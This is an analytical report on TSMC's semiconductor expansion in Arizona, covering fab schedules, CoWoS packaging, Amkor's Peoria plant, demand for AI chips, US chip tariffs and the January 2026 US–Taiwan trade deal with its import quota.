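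TSMC expects volume production of A14 in 2028, and Wei said in October that the company had begun to prepare capacity. To be first with A14, the fifth fab would have to go from bare ground to volume production in about two years. The first fab took three and a half years, at a node TSMC already knew well. The fifth would begin production in mid-2030 at that pace, or in the second half of 2031 at the second fab's planned pace. Taiwan's N-2 rule, which requires chip technology abroad to trail the newest in Taiwan by two generations, could also delay A14 in Arizona.

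Trump may have meant that the fab would be the first in the United States to make TSMC's A14 chips, which is plausible. Translation could also have changed his meaning, since 凤凰网科技 reported the remark in Chinese.

Wei said in October that TSMC plans to start using ASML's next generation of extreme ultraviolet machines, known as high-NA, in 2030. They can print finer patterns than the machines TSMC now uses for production, but they are larger and more expensive. TSMC has not said whether the fifth fab will have any.

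### How many of the 12 plants are fabs

The fifth fab predates the July pledge. TSMC promised it in the March 2025 expansion, 21 months before breaking ground on it in December. That expansion brought the plan to six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Greater Phoenix Economic Council's *TSMC announces $100 billion investment for fabs, packaging and R&D in Arizona* (2025). The four plants pledged in July bring the total to 12, not counting the research centre. TSMC has not announced the start of construction on any of those four.

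It is less clear that all four will be fabs. The Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's economic development agency, said in July that they would be, which would bring the total to 10 fabs and two packaging plants. The City of Phoenix published nearly the same release and also promised four more fabs, but gave the total only as "12 facilities". The U.S. Department of Commerce also gave a total of 12 plants without saying how many would be fabs, and said that the money would pay for both fabs and packaging. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives a wider range, from six to more than 10 fabs.

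TSMC's own account is the best guide, and it does not support the state's version. TSMC says on its website that it intends to build "several more" wafer fabs as well as advanced packaging fabs, and Wei's "four or more" in July covered both kinds. If the total is exactly 12, the simplest reading is three more fabs and one more packaging plant, which would make nine fabs and three packaging plants. TSMC's use of the plural for packaging would suggest two more of each, though two is a small number to call "several". The state could still be right about 10 fabs if TSMC builds more than four plants, but the site would then have at least 13 plants.

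In October 2025 Wei said that TSMC was close to securing a second large plot near the original campus. In early 2026 the company bought 902 acres, which became the South Campus. Together with the first 1,100 acres, this is enough land for development through the mid-2030s, according to *TSMC's Ambitious Expansion Plans in Arizona* (Miller, 2026). TSMC was therefore preparing to go beyond its $165 billion plan months before Wei announced the next $100 billion.

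The South Campus may give TSMC room to expand beyond the 12 plants it has announced without buying more land. The 2025 plan put eight plants and a research centre on about 1,100 acres, or roughly 120 acres each, including roads and utilities. At that density, another 900 acres would hold about seven plants, and the July pledge added only four. The extra room doesn't support Trump's figure of $365 billion, since companies often buy spare land.

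### Wafer capacity and yields

TSMC has published few capacity figures for its Arizona fabs, and all of them are plans. In 2020 it planned for the first fab to process 20,000 wafers a month, and in 2022 it planned about 50,000 a month for the first two fabs together. On its website, TSMC now says only that the campus will process "tens of thousands" a month.

Apple expects the first fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, including chips for the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch, GeekRadar reports. If these were all phone-sized chips of 1 square centimetre, with about 580 good ones per wafer, Apple would need about 14,000 wafers a month. Chips half that size would need about 7,000. Apple alone would therefore take between a third and 70% of the 20,000 wafers a month TSMC planned in 2020. The fab also makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, so its total output could plausibly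 be near the original plan, but this estimate is too rough to show whether the fab is full.

Capacity after the first two fabs is even more uncertain. If each later fab matched the first two's planned average of 25,000 wafers a month, six fabs would process about 150,000 a month and nine about 225,000. These figures are probably a little high for fabs of the same size, because newer nodes need more steps, and so more tools, per wafer. TSMC could compensate by building larger fabs. It could also leave part of a cleanroom empty until customers order more.

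Yields in Arizona seem to be good, though TSMC has given no exact figure. The state and city said in their July releases that yields were comparable to Taiwan's. In October 2024, before volume production began, Bloomberg reported that Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC's US business, had put early yields about four percentage points above those of similar plants in Taiwan. Both claims come from organisations that want the project to look successful, but customers' orders lend them some support. Apple would be unlikely to order 100 million chips a year from a fab with poor yields.

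Two fabs with "comparable" yields on phone chips can differ more on AI processors, which are larger. Suppose that a fab in Taiwan has 0.10 fatal defects per square centimetre and one in Arizona has 0.12. The yield for a phone-sized chip would be 90% in Taiwan and 89% in Arizona. For an AI processor of 8 square centimetres, the yields would be 45% and 38%, so Arizona would produce about 15% fewer fully working processors from each wafer. These defect rates are illustrative, as TSMC has not published the real ones for Phoenix.

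N4 was also a relatively easy process to start with. When the first fab opened, TSMC had been making chips with this family of processes in Taiwan for more than four years, so engineers in Phoenix could copy a process whose main problems their colleagues had already solved. N3 will be almost five years old when the second fab begins production, but N2 will be only about three if the third fab opens around the end of 2028, and the nanosheets N2 uses will be new to Arizona. The third fab will therefore be a harder test of whether TSMC can match its Taiwanese yields in Phoenix.

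## Packaging the chips in Arizona

The first Phoenix fab produces wafers of working circuits, but these must be packaged before they can be used in a server. Packaging puts memory beside the circuits and gives them contacts large enough for a circuit board. TSMC has no packaging plant running in Arizona, so it sends the wafers for AI processors to Taiwan.

AI processors need advanced packaging mainly because of memory. A large AI model keeps billions of numbers in memory that the processor has to read repeatedly, and the speed of these reads often limits the whole system. Designers therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Nvidia's Blackwell processor has eight HBM stacks, each with 1,024 data connections, so it needs more than 8,000 connections within a few centimetres. That is far too dense for an ordinary circuit board.

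### One processor, step by step

Blackwell's main version has two processor dies (bare chips cut from a wafer) and eight memory stacks. TSMC joins them with CoWoS, which stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". The "wafer" in the name is a second wafer, separate from the one from the Phoenix fab, and holds the connecting layers, called interposers. The memory and processor dies sit side by side on the interposer, although press reports sometimes say that CoWoS stacks the memory on the processor.

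TSMC first tests the processor dies while they are still on the wafer. A machine presses fine needles onto the contacts of each die, runs electrical tests, and records which dies work. TSMC then grinds the wafer thinner and saws it into individual dies. The memory maker tests its stacks separately.

Next, a machine places the good dies and memory stacks on the interposer wafer and solders them in place with thousands of microscopic bumps. TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* calls this a "chip-last" process because the interposer's wiring is finished before the chips are attached. TSMC can therefore reject a faulty interposer before putting expensive chips on it.

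WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* describes the remaining steps in the original version of CoWoS, which uses a silicon interposer. TSMC grinds down the back of the interposer wafer to expose the ends of the vertical copper connections inside. It adds larger solder bumps there and cuts the wafer into units, each with its own processor dies and memory. Each unit then goes onto a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that spreads the connections out far enough for the server's main board. After adding a lid or frame, the packaging company tests the complete processor, often while it is hot and under load.

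The tests before assembly matter because it is hard to replace a bad part afterwards. If a package has n parts, and each is sound and correctly attached with probability p, the whole package works with probability

P = p^n.

A Blackwell package has 10 parts, counting only its two processor dies and eight memory stacks. As an illustration, if each part had a 99.5% chance of working once packaged, about 95% of the packages would work, but at 98% only about 82% would. A single bad memory stack can ruin both processor dies and the seven other stacks, so a new packaging plant can waste a lot of good silicon while its engineers are learning.

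### Three kinds of interposer, and two other methods

TSMC's *CoWoS* describes three versions of the method. CoWoS-S, in production since 2012, has an interposer made from a single piece of silicon. TSMC makes these interposers up to about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 times the reticle size, which is the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The silicon carries wiring less than a micrometre wide. TSMC noted in its 2022 annual report that the silicon also has built-in capacitors, which help keep the power supply steady.

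CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. This interposer is more flexible, which puts less stress on the solder joints when the package heats up, but its lines are at least 2 micrometres wide. CoWoS-L combines the two approaches. Most of its interposer is moulded material with relatively coarse wiring, and small silicon bridges provide fine wiring where two chips meet.

Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, which TSMC has made in volume since 2024. CoWoS-L started at 3.5 times the reticle size, slightly more than TSMC offers in CoWoS-S. Its bridges let Blackwell's two large dies exchange data fast enough to work as one processor.

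TSMC's SoIC method stacks dies directly on top of each other. Designers can then place the stack on a CoWoS interposer beside the memory. Phone processors usually need neither SoIC nor CoWoS. Apple's have long used a cheaper method called InFO (integrated fan-out), in which TSMC builds thin wiring layers around the chip without a separate interposer.

### The trip back to Taiwan

In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Phoenix, but TSMC still had to package its dies into finished processors in Taiwan. Over a year later, dies from Phoenix still go to Taiwan because the Arizona packaging plants are not ready. The memory stacks also go there, mostly from South Korea. The finished processors then travel to server factories, some in the United States, so a die made in Phoenix may cross the Pacific twice before it reaches an American data centre.

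The trip is inconvenient but probably adds little to the cost. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams, and a standard box holds 25. At 65 large dies per wafer, a box carries about 1,600 dies, enough for 800 Blackwell processors if Nvidia could use them all. With a yield of 45% and no salvage of faulty dies, a box would hold enough for about 360. Air freight for a box costs very little compared with the price of that many processors, and the flight is short compared with the months the wafers spend in the fab.

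The case for packaging chips in Arizona depends mostly on security of supply, tariffs and total capacity, and much less on freight. A packaging plant next to the fab also helps engineers when a die fails only after packaging, because they can compare fabrication and packaging without waiting for parts from another continent.

Intel already offers an alternative in the United States. It packages chips in New Mexico with EMIB, which uses small silicon bridges inside the substrate instead of a large interposer, and it offers to package dies made by other foundries. But Nvidia designed Blackwell for CoWoS-L, so switching would require redesigning the package and testing it again.

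### TSMC's two packaging plants

In January 2026 Wei said TSMC was applying for permits for the first of its two planned packaging plants in Phoenix. Early construction had begun by late April. Phoenix Business Journal reported that Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president and deputy co-chief operations officer, then told Reuters that TSMC would build CoWoS and "3D integrated circuit" capability in Arizona before 2029. The second term probably means SoIC. Zhang called the date "still our goal", so TSMC had apparently set it earlier.

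In January, Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) repeated a TrendForce report that both packaging plants would begin operating by 2028. That fits Zhang's date for the first plant but looks early for the second, because TSMC has not announced that construction has started. GeekRadar notes that TSMC's December announcement gave no packaging dates and did not say which chips the plants would handle.

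The end-of-2028 target for the first packaging plant is believable. It allows 32 months from April 2026, whereas the first fab took about 42 months from the start of construction to volume production. A packaging plant should be quicker to build and start up, because it works with features measured in micrometres and has no extreme ultraviolet machines. But Zhang spoke of building a "capability", which could mean a line ready to run test packages, and volume production might come some months later.

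The second fab is due to begin making N3 chips in the third quarter of 2027. If TSMC's packaging plant opens at the end of 2028, any AI dies from that fab will have to be packaged elsewhere for more than a year. Blackwell will be old when the plant opens, so the plant will probably work mostly on newer processors in larger packages.

TSMC will have to equip the plant for those larger packages. In October Wei said TSMC was already mass-producing packages at five times the reticle size and developing versions at nine and 14 times, according to 华尔街见闻. He believed no other company could yet produce the five-times version, and said yields were very good. TSMC has not said which sizes it plans to make in Phoenix.

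TSMC has not said how many packaging plants the July 2026 pledge will add, or given the capacity of the first two, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the Arizona site will be able to package all the AI dies it makes.

### Amkor's plant in Peoria

Amkor, an American company that packages and tests chips for others, may open a packaging plant in Arizona before TSMC does. It broke ground in Peoria, next to Phoenix, in October 2025. At the time, it planned to finish the first building in mid-2027 and begin production in early 2028.

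In October 2024, TSMC and Amkor signed a memorandum under which TSMC would buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Peoria, particularly for customers of TSMC's Phoenix fabs. According to TSMC (2024), the companies would choose the packaging methods together, and they gave InFO and CoWoS as examples. In June 2026 they signed a 10-year agreement, which Amkor (2026) describes as a "collaboration framework" for TSMC to buy these services. The announcement gave no volumes, prices or packaging methods.

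The 10-year term makes the arrangement firmer than the memorandum, but it doesn't show that Amkor will package Blackwell-type processors from start to finish. CoWoS has two stages, joining the chips to the interposer and then mounting the result on a substrate. TSMC has long outsourced some of the second stage while doing most of the first itself. Amkor might also begin with the second stage in Arizona, and AI dies from Phoenix would then still need a CoWoS line elsewhere until TSMC's own plant opened.

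Amkor's early capacity may also go largely to phone chips. Apple said in 2023 that it would be the plant's first and largest customer, using it to package chips made at the nearby TSMC fab. Those chips need simpler packaging than AI processors, and Apple probably takes a large share of that fab's output.

In September 2026 Amkor announced a second phase, which raised its planned investment from $7 billion to about $12 billion. The company said customers' commitments had already exceeded the first phase's 33,000 square metres of cleanroom. The second phase would add 60,000 square metres, and Amkor expects to start building it in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029. It plans to employ more than 3,500 people across the site, where it will add solder bumps to wafers, test them, assemble packages and test the finished products.

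In its announcement, Amkor calls the campus the first US site where an outside packaging company does advanced packaging "in high volume". The present tense is misleading because the first phase is still under construction.

### How scarce packaging is

Wei said on 16 July that TSMC's CoWoS capacity was "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). OSATs are outside packaging and testing companies such as Amkor. Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel's EMIB, so he had a reason to stress demand for TSMC's method, but the company's spending supports his claim.

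TSMC is expanding its packaging capacity much faster in Taiwan than in Arizona. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* reports that two of the company's packaging plants in Chiayi, a southern county, are already in volume production, and that a Taiwanese minister said at a groundbreaking ceremony there that TSMC would add three more. Those three alone would outnumber the two packaging plants TSMC has firmly planned for Phoenix. Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* reports that one of the world's largest packaging centres is replacing sugarcane fields in the small city of Taibao.

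Later evidence also suggests that capacity remained short. Amkor had sold more than its first phase's capacity by September. In October an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would take over packaging work that a competitor failed to deliver. Wei did not answer directly and said that getting TSMC customers' products to market came first. His answer is weak evidence of a shortage, but a company with idle packaging lines would probably have said yes.

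The shortage is harder to fix because packages are getting larger. By simple geometry, a 300 mm wafer has room for about 17 square interposers of 2,700 square millimetres, 10 to 12 at five times the reticle size, or two or three at 14 times. A plant processing the same number of wafers each month would finish far fewer of the larger packages, though each would contain more computing power. TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel that wastes less space at the edges. Wei presented it in October as a way to control future costs.

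The Next Web calls packaging the tightest bottleneck in the AI supply chain. Nvidia's long-term deal with the South Korean company SK Hynix secures HBM4, the next generation of memory, but does not increase packaging capacity, although The Next Web says it was meant to relieve the packaging bottleneck. Packaging, memory and N3 wafers are all in short supply, and the scarcest of them limits how many processors Nvidia can ship. More wafers from Phoenix will not produce more AI processors unless packaging capacity and memory supply also increase.

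### What Arizona would still import

Once both companies' plants are running, an AI processor could go through every TSMC stage in Arizona and still depend on parts from Asia.

| Part or step | Main location in December 2026 | Prospects in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | Taiwan, with some N4 dies from Phoenix | N3 from 2027, N2 by about 2030 |
| Interposers and silicon bridges | Taiwan | Possible, but TSMC has announced no plan |
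| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | None announced |
| Joining chips to the interposer | Taiwan | TSMC's first plant, before 2029 |
| Substrates | Japan and Taiwan | No large supplier |
| Mounting on the substrate and final testing | Taiwan | Amkor from 2028, then TSMC |

Memory is the most important import. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in volume, and memory probably costs more than the processor dies in a Blackwell package. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to stack and package HBM from 2028, but it would still bring the memory chips from South Korea. Micron is building memory fabs in Idaho and plans to package HBM in the United States, so it may become the first supplier to make HBM entirely in the country. HBM4 also creates a new link to Taiwan, because SK Hynix buys the bottom chip of each stack from TSMC.

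The packaging plants also need substrates, and the largest suppliers include Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan. Substrates for AI processors have many layers of copper wiring, separated by an insulating film that comes almost entirely from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto. American factories make very few substrates of this kind. Larger packages need larger substrates, which are harder to keep flat and have lower yields.

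The interposers could come from several places. AnandTech's *3DFabric* notes that the processor, the memory and the interposer can all have different manufacturers. Silicon interposers and bridges need only older chipmaking technology, which TSMC's Phoenix fabs are not designed for. TSMC could add a line for them at a packaging plant or ship them from Taiwan. These parts are light and keep well, so TSMC could also store several months' supply in Arizona, as it could with memory and substrates.

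## Why TSMC is expanding: customer orders, tariffs and the US–Taiwan trade deal

TSMC and the US government give different reasons for the Arizona expansion. Wei said in July that the $100 billion TSMC was then adding would meet several years of demand from American customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce presented the same investment as a result of the January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan. Both could be partly right. Strong demand explains why TSMC needs more fabs, but not on its own why it would build so many of them in Arizona when most of its engineers, suppliers and packaging plants are in Taiwan.

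### Demand for TSMC's chips

Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC made a record net profit in the second quarter of 2026, and the company made another in the third. In January, TSMC expected its revenue in US dollars to grow by close to 30% in 2026. It raised the forecast to over 40% in July and to about 44% in October. Revenue in 2025 was about $122 billion, so the October forecast implies about $176 billion for 2026, about $17 billion more than the January forecast implied.

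Much of the growth comes from AI. High-performance computing, TSMC's category for chips in data centres, personal computers and networks, brought in 58% of its revenue in 2025. Data-centre processors for training and running AI models brought in a high-teens percentage of revenue. In January TSMC forecast that revenue from these processors would grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, which would be roughly a ninefold increase. Their share in 2026 is probably well above the 2025 figure.

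Wei said on the January earnings call that he was nervous about this demand, because building too much capacity would be a disaster for TSMC. He had spent several months asking cloud companies, his customers' customers, whether AI was really helping their businesses, and he said they had shown him evidence that it was. When he asked whether a lack of electricity would delay their data centres, they told him that they had planned their power supply years earlier and that the bottleneck was TSMC's chips.

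Cloud companies have an interest in saying this, since TSMC would bear most of the cost of any fabs it didn't need. But the shortages of N3 wafers and CoWoS packaging suggest they were right. TSMC has also been raising its prices. According to press reports in late 2025, it planned to charge roughly 3–10% more for its most advanced nodes in 2026, with further increases to follow. The company doesn't comment on particular prices.

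Price rises are only weak evidence of a shortage, because TSMC's customers have few alternatives. Industry estimates give it about 70% of the foundry market by revenue, and it makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. This dominance also weakens the commercial case for Arizona. Companies that want the newest chips have to buy most of them from TSMC wherever it makes them, so it would probably lose few orders by expanding only in Taiwan. Some customers may still be willing to pay more for a second location in case an earthquake, blockade or war stops production in Taiwan.

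### What customers make in Arizona

Two customers gave production figures in their speeches at the December ceremony, according to Deutscher.

| Customer | Arizona production so far | Source of the figure | Later plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | More than 100 million chips by the end of 2026 | Tim Cook's speech | Packaging at Amkor's plant in Peoria |
| AMD | Millions of processors shipped | Lisa Su's speech | Server processors on N2, then chips on A14 |
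| Nvidia | Blackwell dies since October 2025 | No volume given | Up to $500 billion of AI equipment made in the US by 2029, with several partners |
| Broadcom | No volume given | | |
| Qualcomm | No volume given | | |

Cook's figure is more useful than Su's, although Deutscher's wording doesn't make clear whether it covers only 2026 or all production since late 2024. GeekRadar says it is for 2026. Su's "millions" could mean very different amounts of work for the fab, because an AMD desktop processor may contain a single computing die of about 70 square millimetres, while a large server processor can contain 16 of them. Two million processors would therefore need between about 2,000 and 40,000 wafers.

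These figures show that Apple and AMD use the first fab heavily, but not how much capacity customers have booked in the later fabs. Nvidia's plan is larger but less specific. Its $500 billion figure is the value of finished AI equipment, most of which TSMC doesn't make, and Nvidia described the figure as an upper limit.

Customers' interest in Arizona also has political causes. Nvidia announced its plan in April 2025, less than two weeks after Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world. In August 2025 Cook stood beside Trump at the White House and raised Apple's planned US spending to $600 billion. At the same event Trump threatened a 100% tariff on chips and promised to exempt companies building in the United States. Wei is probably right that American customers want chips from Arizona, but some want them because of the tariff threat.

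Liu (2026), in *TSMC boosts US manufacturing as Taiwan chip designers wait on moving production*, links the July pledge to demand from major US customers and describes Taiwanese chip designers as waiting. The Taiwanese companies, which have less to gain from pleasing Washington, seem to be in less of a hurry to move production.

### The tariff on AI chips

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to restrict imports on national security grounds. The Commerce Department began a Section 232 investigation of semiconductors in April 2025 and reported to Trump that December. It found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs. Trump then imposed a 25% tariff from 15 January 2026. His proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing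 Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), applies the tariff to very few chips.

The tariff covers a processor, or a product containing one, only if it falls into one of two narrow bands. Each band sets limits on memory bandwidth and on total processing performance (TPP), which is

TPP = 2 × M × b,

where M is the number of multiply-and-add operations the processor can do per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. Manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so TPP is simply the advertised speed times the number of bits. Nvidia's H200, for example, can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832.

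The lower band runs from 14,000 to 17,500 TPP, with a memory bandwidth of 4,500–5,000 gigabytes per second. The upper band runs from 20,800 to 21,100 TPP, with a bandwidth of 5,800–6,200 gigabytes per second. Applying these limits to the published specifications of four AI processors gives the following results.

| Processor | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB per second | Covered by the tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
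| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* also lists the H200 and the MI325X as covered by the tariff. The tariff doesn't apply to Blackwell, which is faster than either, so it gives Nvidia no incentive to make Blackwell dies in Phoenix.

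The bands make more sense as part of US policy on China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax a chip from Taiwan when it enters the United States on its way to China. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, but Trump's proclamation rules this out. The law firm White & Case reads the measure in a similar way in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, which describes the covered products as those "not intended for use in the United States".

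Even the chips covered by the tariff are exempt for most uses in the United States. The exemptions include data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the commerce secretary can add others. The data centre exemption is for large sites, those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. As a result, importers paid little or no tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026).

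### The tariffs still under discussion

Trump's proclamation also describes a second phase, with "significant" tariffs on a much wider range of chips, chipmaking equipment and products that contain chips. Companies investing in US chip production would pay less. The commerce secretary was to update Trump on the market for data-centre chips by 1 July 2026, so Trump could decide whether to change the existing tariff. Stan (2026) reported in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the Commerce Department had not published its findings by late August.

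Ending the data-centre exemption would be expensive for companies building AI systems. Stan cites an estimate from the Computer and Communications Industry Association that it would cost the US economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. The association represents large technology companies, which would pay much of the cost. A 25% duty on all the processing units Hsiao counts would raise about $72 billion a year if imports continued at the same rate. That money would go to the US government, so it wouldn't all be a loss to the economy, and the $90 billion estimate may be too high.

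In September Lutnick said the administration was preparing a "targeted" tariff policy for chips, according to Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026). He said companies that produced in the United States would not pay, and those that did not build there should expect tariffs. The administration still had not announced the wider tariff by 26 November, according to 謝's *美國「232調查」 鄭麗君：無人機獲15%不疊加為全球最低* (2026).

After the Phoenix ceremony on 4 December, Trump warned that companies without US plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). He didn't say that chips would face the highest rate, and a 300% tariff on chips in general would probably stop the construction of AI data centres, which he wants to encourage. The threat still matters to TSMC because the company has to plan its fabs years before it knows what the tariff will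 be.

Taiwan also faces tariffs under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to penalise unfair trade practices.

| Measure | State in early December 2026 | Rate | Effect on Taiwanese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232, first phase | In force since 15 January | 25% | Covers very few, and exempts most US uses |
| Section 232, second phase | Threatened | Not announced | Taiwan expects no duty within a quota and at most 15% above it |
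| Section 301, on excess manufacturing capacity | Proposed in November | 15%, or up to 25% under an alternative | Would exempt chips, computers and servers |

SETN's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* reports the planned exemption in the last row. Cheng Li-chiun, the vice premier who leads Taiwan's trade negotiations, expects the final decision in January 2027, according to 洪's *美擬對台課15％產能過剩關稅 鄭麗君：有信心續享2232項產品豁免* (2026). If the final decision keeps the exemption, the second phase of the Section 232 tariff will be the only tariff in the table that could seriously harm TSMC.

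### The January 2026 trade deal

The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum of understanding on trade and investment on 15 January 2026, the day the 25% tariff took effect. The two governments have no formal diplomatic relations, so the American Institute in Taiwan and Taiwan's representative office in Washington signed for them. The U.S. Department of Commerce published the official summary, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*.

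The United States agreed to cap its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15%, down from 20%. The 15% includes the ordinary import duty, so a product with an ordinary rate of 4% would be taxed at 15% in total instead of 19%. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in US chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan would also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to help its companies invest.

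The 15% rate was of little direct value to TSMC, because chips were already exempt from the reciprocal tariffs. It lost its legal basis on 20 February, when the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority by imposing such tariffs under an emergency powers law, according to Taiwan's central bank. The administration switched to a temporary tariff and its powers under sections 232 and 301. In July it introduced a 10% duty on certain Taiwanese goods, but Cheng said the rate was not final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). November's proposal would bring the rate back to 15%.

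The ruling did not affect Section 232, so Trump can still threaten chip tariffs and Taiwan still wants protection from them. But the legal standing of that protection is unclear. The fuller trade agreement that the two sides signed on 12 February doesn't mention Section 232, according to the trade-law blog International Trade Insights. The US promise of better treatment for Taiwanese chips is in the January memorandum, and the office of the US Trade Representative repeated it in its *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

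The Commerce Department describes the $250 billion as new investment and as a minimum, but *U.S. formalizes tariff concessions for Taiwan under investment MOU* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) describes it as "up to" $250 billion. TSMC's July pledge would cover 40% of the total, or 80% together with its March 2025 pledge, if the earlier pledge counts as new. Few other Taiwanese companies could invest this much, so Taiwan's government could hardly have kept its side of the deal without TSMC.

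The credit guarantees matter more to TSMC's suppliers. Cheng said the government would guarantee 50–60% of each loan, and that each dollar set aside would support 15 to 20 dollars of guarantees, according to Taiwan Today. She put the funding needed at between $6.25 billion and $10 billion. These figures fit together if the $250 billion is the total amount of lending:

$250 billion × 50% ÷ 20 = $6.25 billion

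$250 billion × 60% ÷ 15 = $10 billion

On this reading, the government would guarantee $125–150 billion, not the full $250 billion. TSMC can pay for fabs from its profits and borrow cheaply without help, but a small chemical or equipment company following it to Phoenix might not get a loan without a guarantee.

### How a US fab earns duty-free imports

The most important part of the deal for TSMC is a quota for imports from Taiwan. While a Taiwanese company is building new chip capacity in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the plant is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. During construction, the company would pay a reduced rate on imports above the quota. Cheng said in November that the rate would be 15% or less, including ordinary duties, according to 謝.

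Suppose TSMC builds a fab that can process 25,000 wafers a month, the average it once planned for its first two Arizona fabs.

| Stage | Duty-free imports per month | Made in Arizona per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | 2.5 × 25,000 = 62,500 wafers | 0 | 62,500 wafers |
| After completion | 1.5 × 25,000 = 37,500 wafers | 25,000 wafers | 62,500 wafers |

The quota falls when the fab opens, but the fab's own output exactly makes up the difference, so TSMC could supply the same number of wafers to the US market duty-free before and after. A company that could manufacture more cheaply in Taiwan might therefore prefer to build slowly to keep the larger quota longer. The Commerce Department can limit this, because the larger quota applies only during an "approved construction period".

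The quota's value depends on the tariff it avoids. If the chips on each wafer had a customs value of $20,000, a 15% duty would cost $3,000 per wafer. The construction quota covers 750,000 wafers a year, so it would save up to $2.25 billion a year. At the 100% rate Trump threatened in August 2025, it would save up to $15 billion a year. The four plants in the July pledge would cost an average of $25 billion each, so the quota would help cover a plant's cost at 15% but could be the main reason to build one at 100%.

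TSMC would need a lot of US capacity to protect all its exports. Mark Li of Bernstein, an investment research firm, calculated that they would all be duty-free once 40% of its capacity was in the United States, The Decoder reports. The result follows from the quota for completed plants. If s is the US share of TSMC's capacity, Taiwan has the remaining 1 − s, and the quota covers all of it when

1.5 × s ≥ 1 − s,

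which gives s ≥ 0.4.

This calculation assumes that TSMC sends everything it makes in Taiwan to the United States. If it sent only half, a US share of 25% would be enough. TSMC said in 2025 that its six-fab plan would put about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips in Arizona. At that share, the quota would cover shipments of half of Taiwan's output at those nodes, with some left over. Chips from older nodes would use part of the same quota, though, and TSMC makes far more of those in Taiwan.

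These calculations also assume that the two governments will measure capacity in wafers, which they have not confirmed. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, has described the quota as 2.5 times the amount a company invests, according to the Central News Agency. On that basis, a company that built a $25 billion plant could import $62.5 billion of goods duty-free, far more than in the example above. The Commerce Department's capacity-based version is probably the better guide because it is the official summary. TrendForce reports that the quota covers chips and wafers.

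It is also unclear how the quota would treat a Taiwanese chip that arrives inside a server or a phone. Many of TSMC's chips enter the United States this way, usually imported by Apple or a server maker rather than by TSMC. In May, Cheng said Taiwan would help companies negotiate their individual quotas and the products they cover, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan seeks reassurances as U.S. weighs potential semiconductor tariffs* (2026). She wanted to settle these terms before any wider tariff began. In June, she said that until they were settled, the later the tariff came the better, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026).

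The quota would protect TSMC against a tariff that doesn't exist yet, so for now it saves the company almost nothing. Its size depends on how much capacity TSMC plans to build, which gives the company a reason to announce large plans before the United States settles the terms.

### Comparing the pledges with the threats and the orders

TSMC made its first Arizona pledges from 2020 to 2024, before Trump returned to office and the current tariff threats began. Politics influenced those decisions too, but through subsidies.

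| Date | In Washington | At TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | Trump threatens chip tariffs of 25% to 100% | |
| March 2025 | Trump hosts Wei at the White House | Pledges $100 billion more |
| April 2025 | Commerce Department begins its Section 232 investigation | Breaks ground on the third fab |
| January 2026 | 25% tariff takes effect and the US and Taiwan sign the deal | Moves the second fab's production forward, citing customers |
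| May–June 2026 | Taiwan asks to settle the quotas before any wider tariff | Board authorises up to $20 billion for the Arizona subsidiary |
| July 2026 | Review of data-centre chips is due | Pledges another $100 billion |
| December 2026 | Trump warns of tariffs of up to 300% | Breaks ground on the fifth fab and says its total is still $265 billion |

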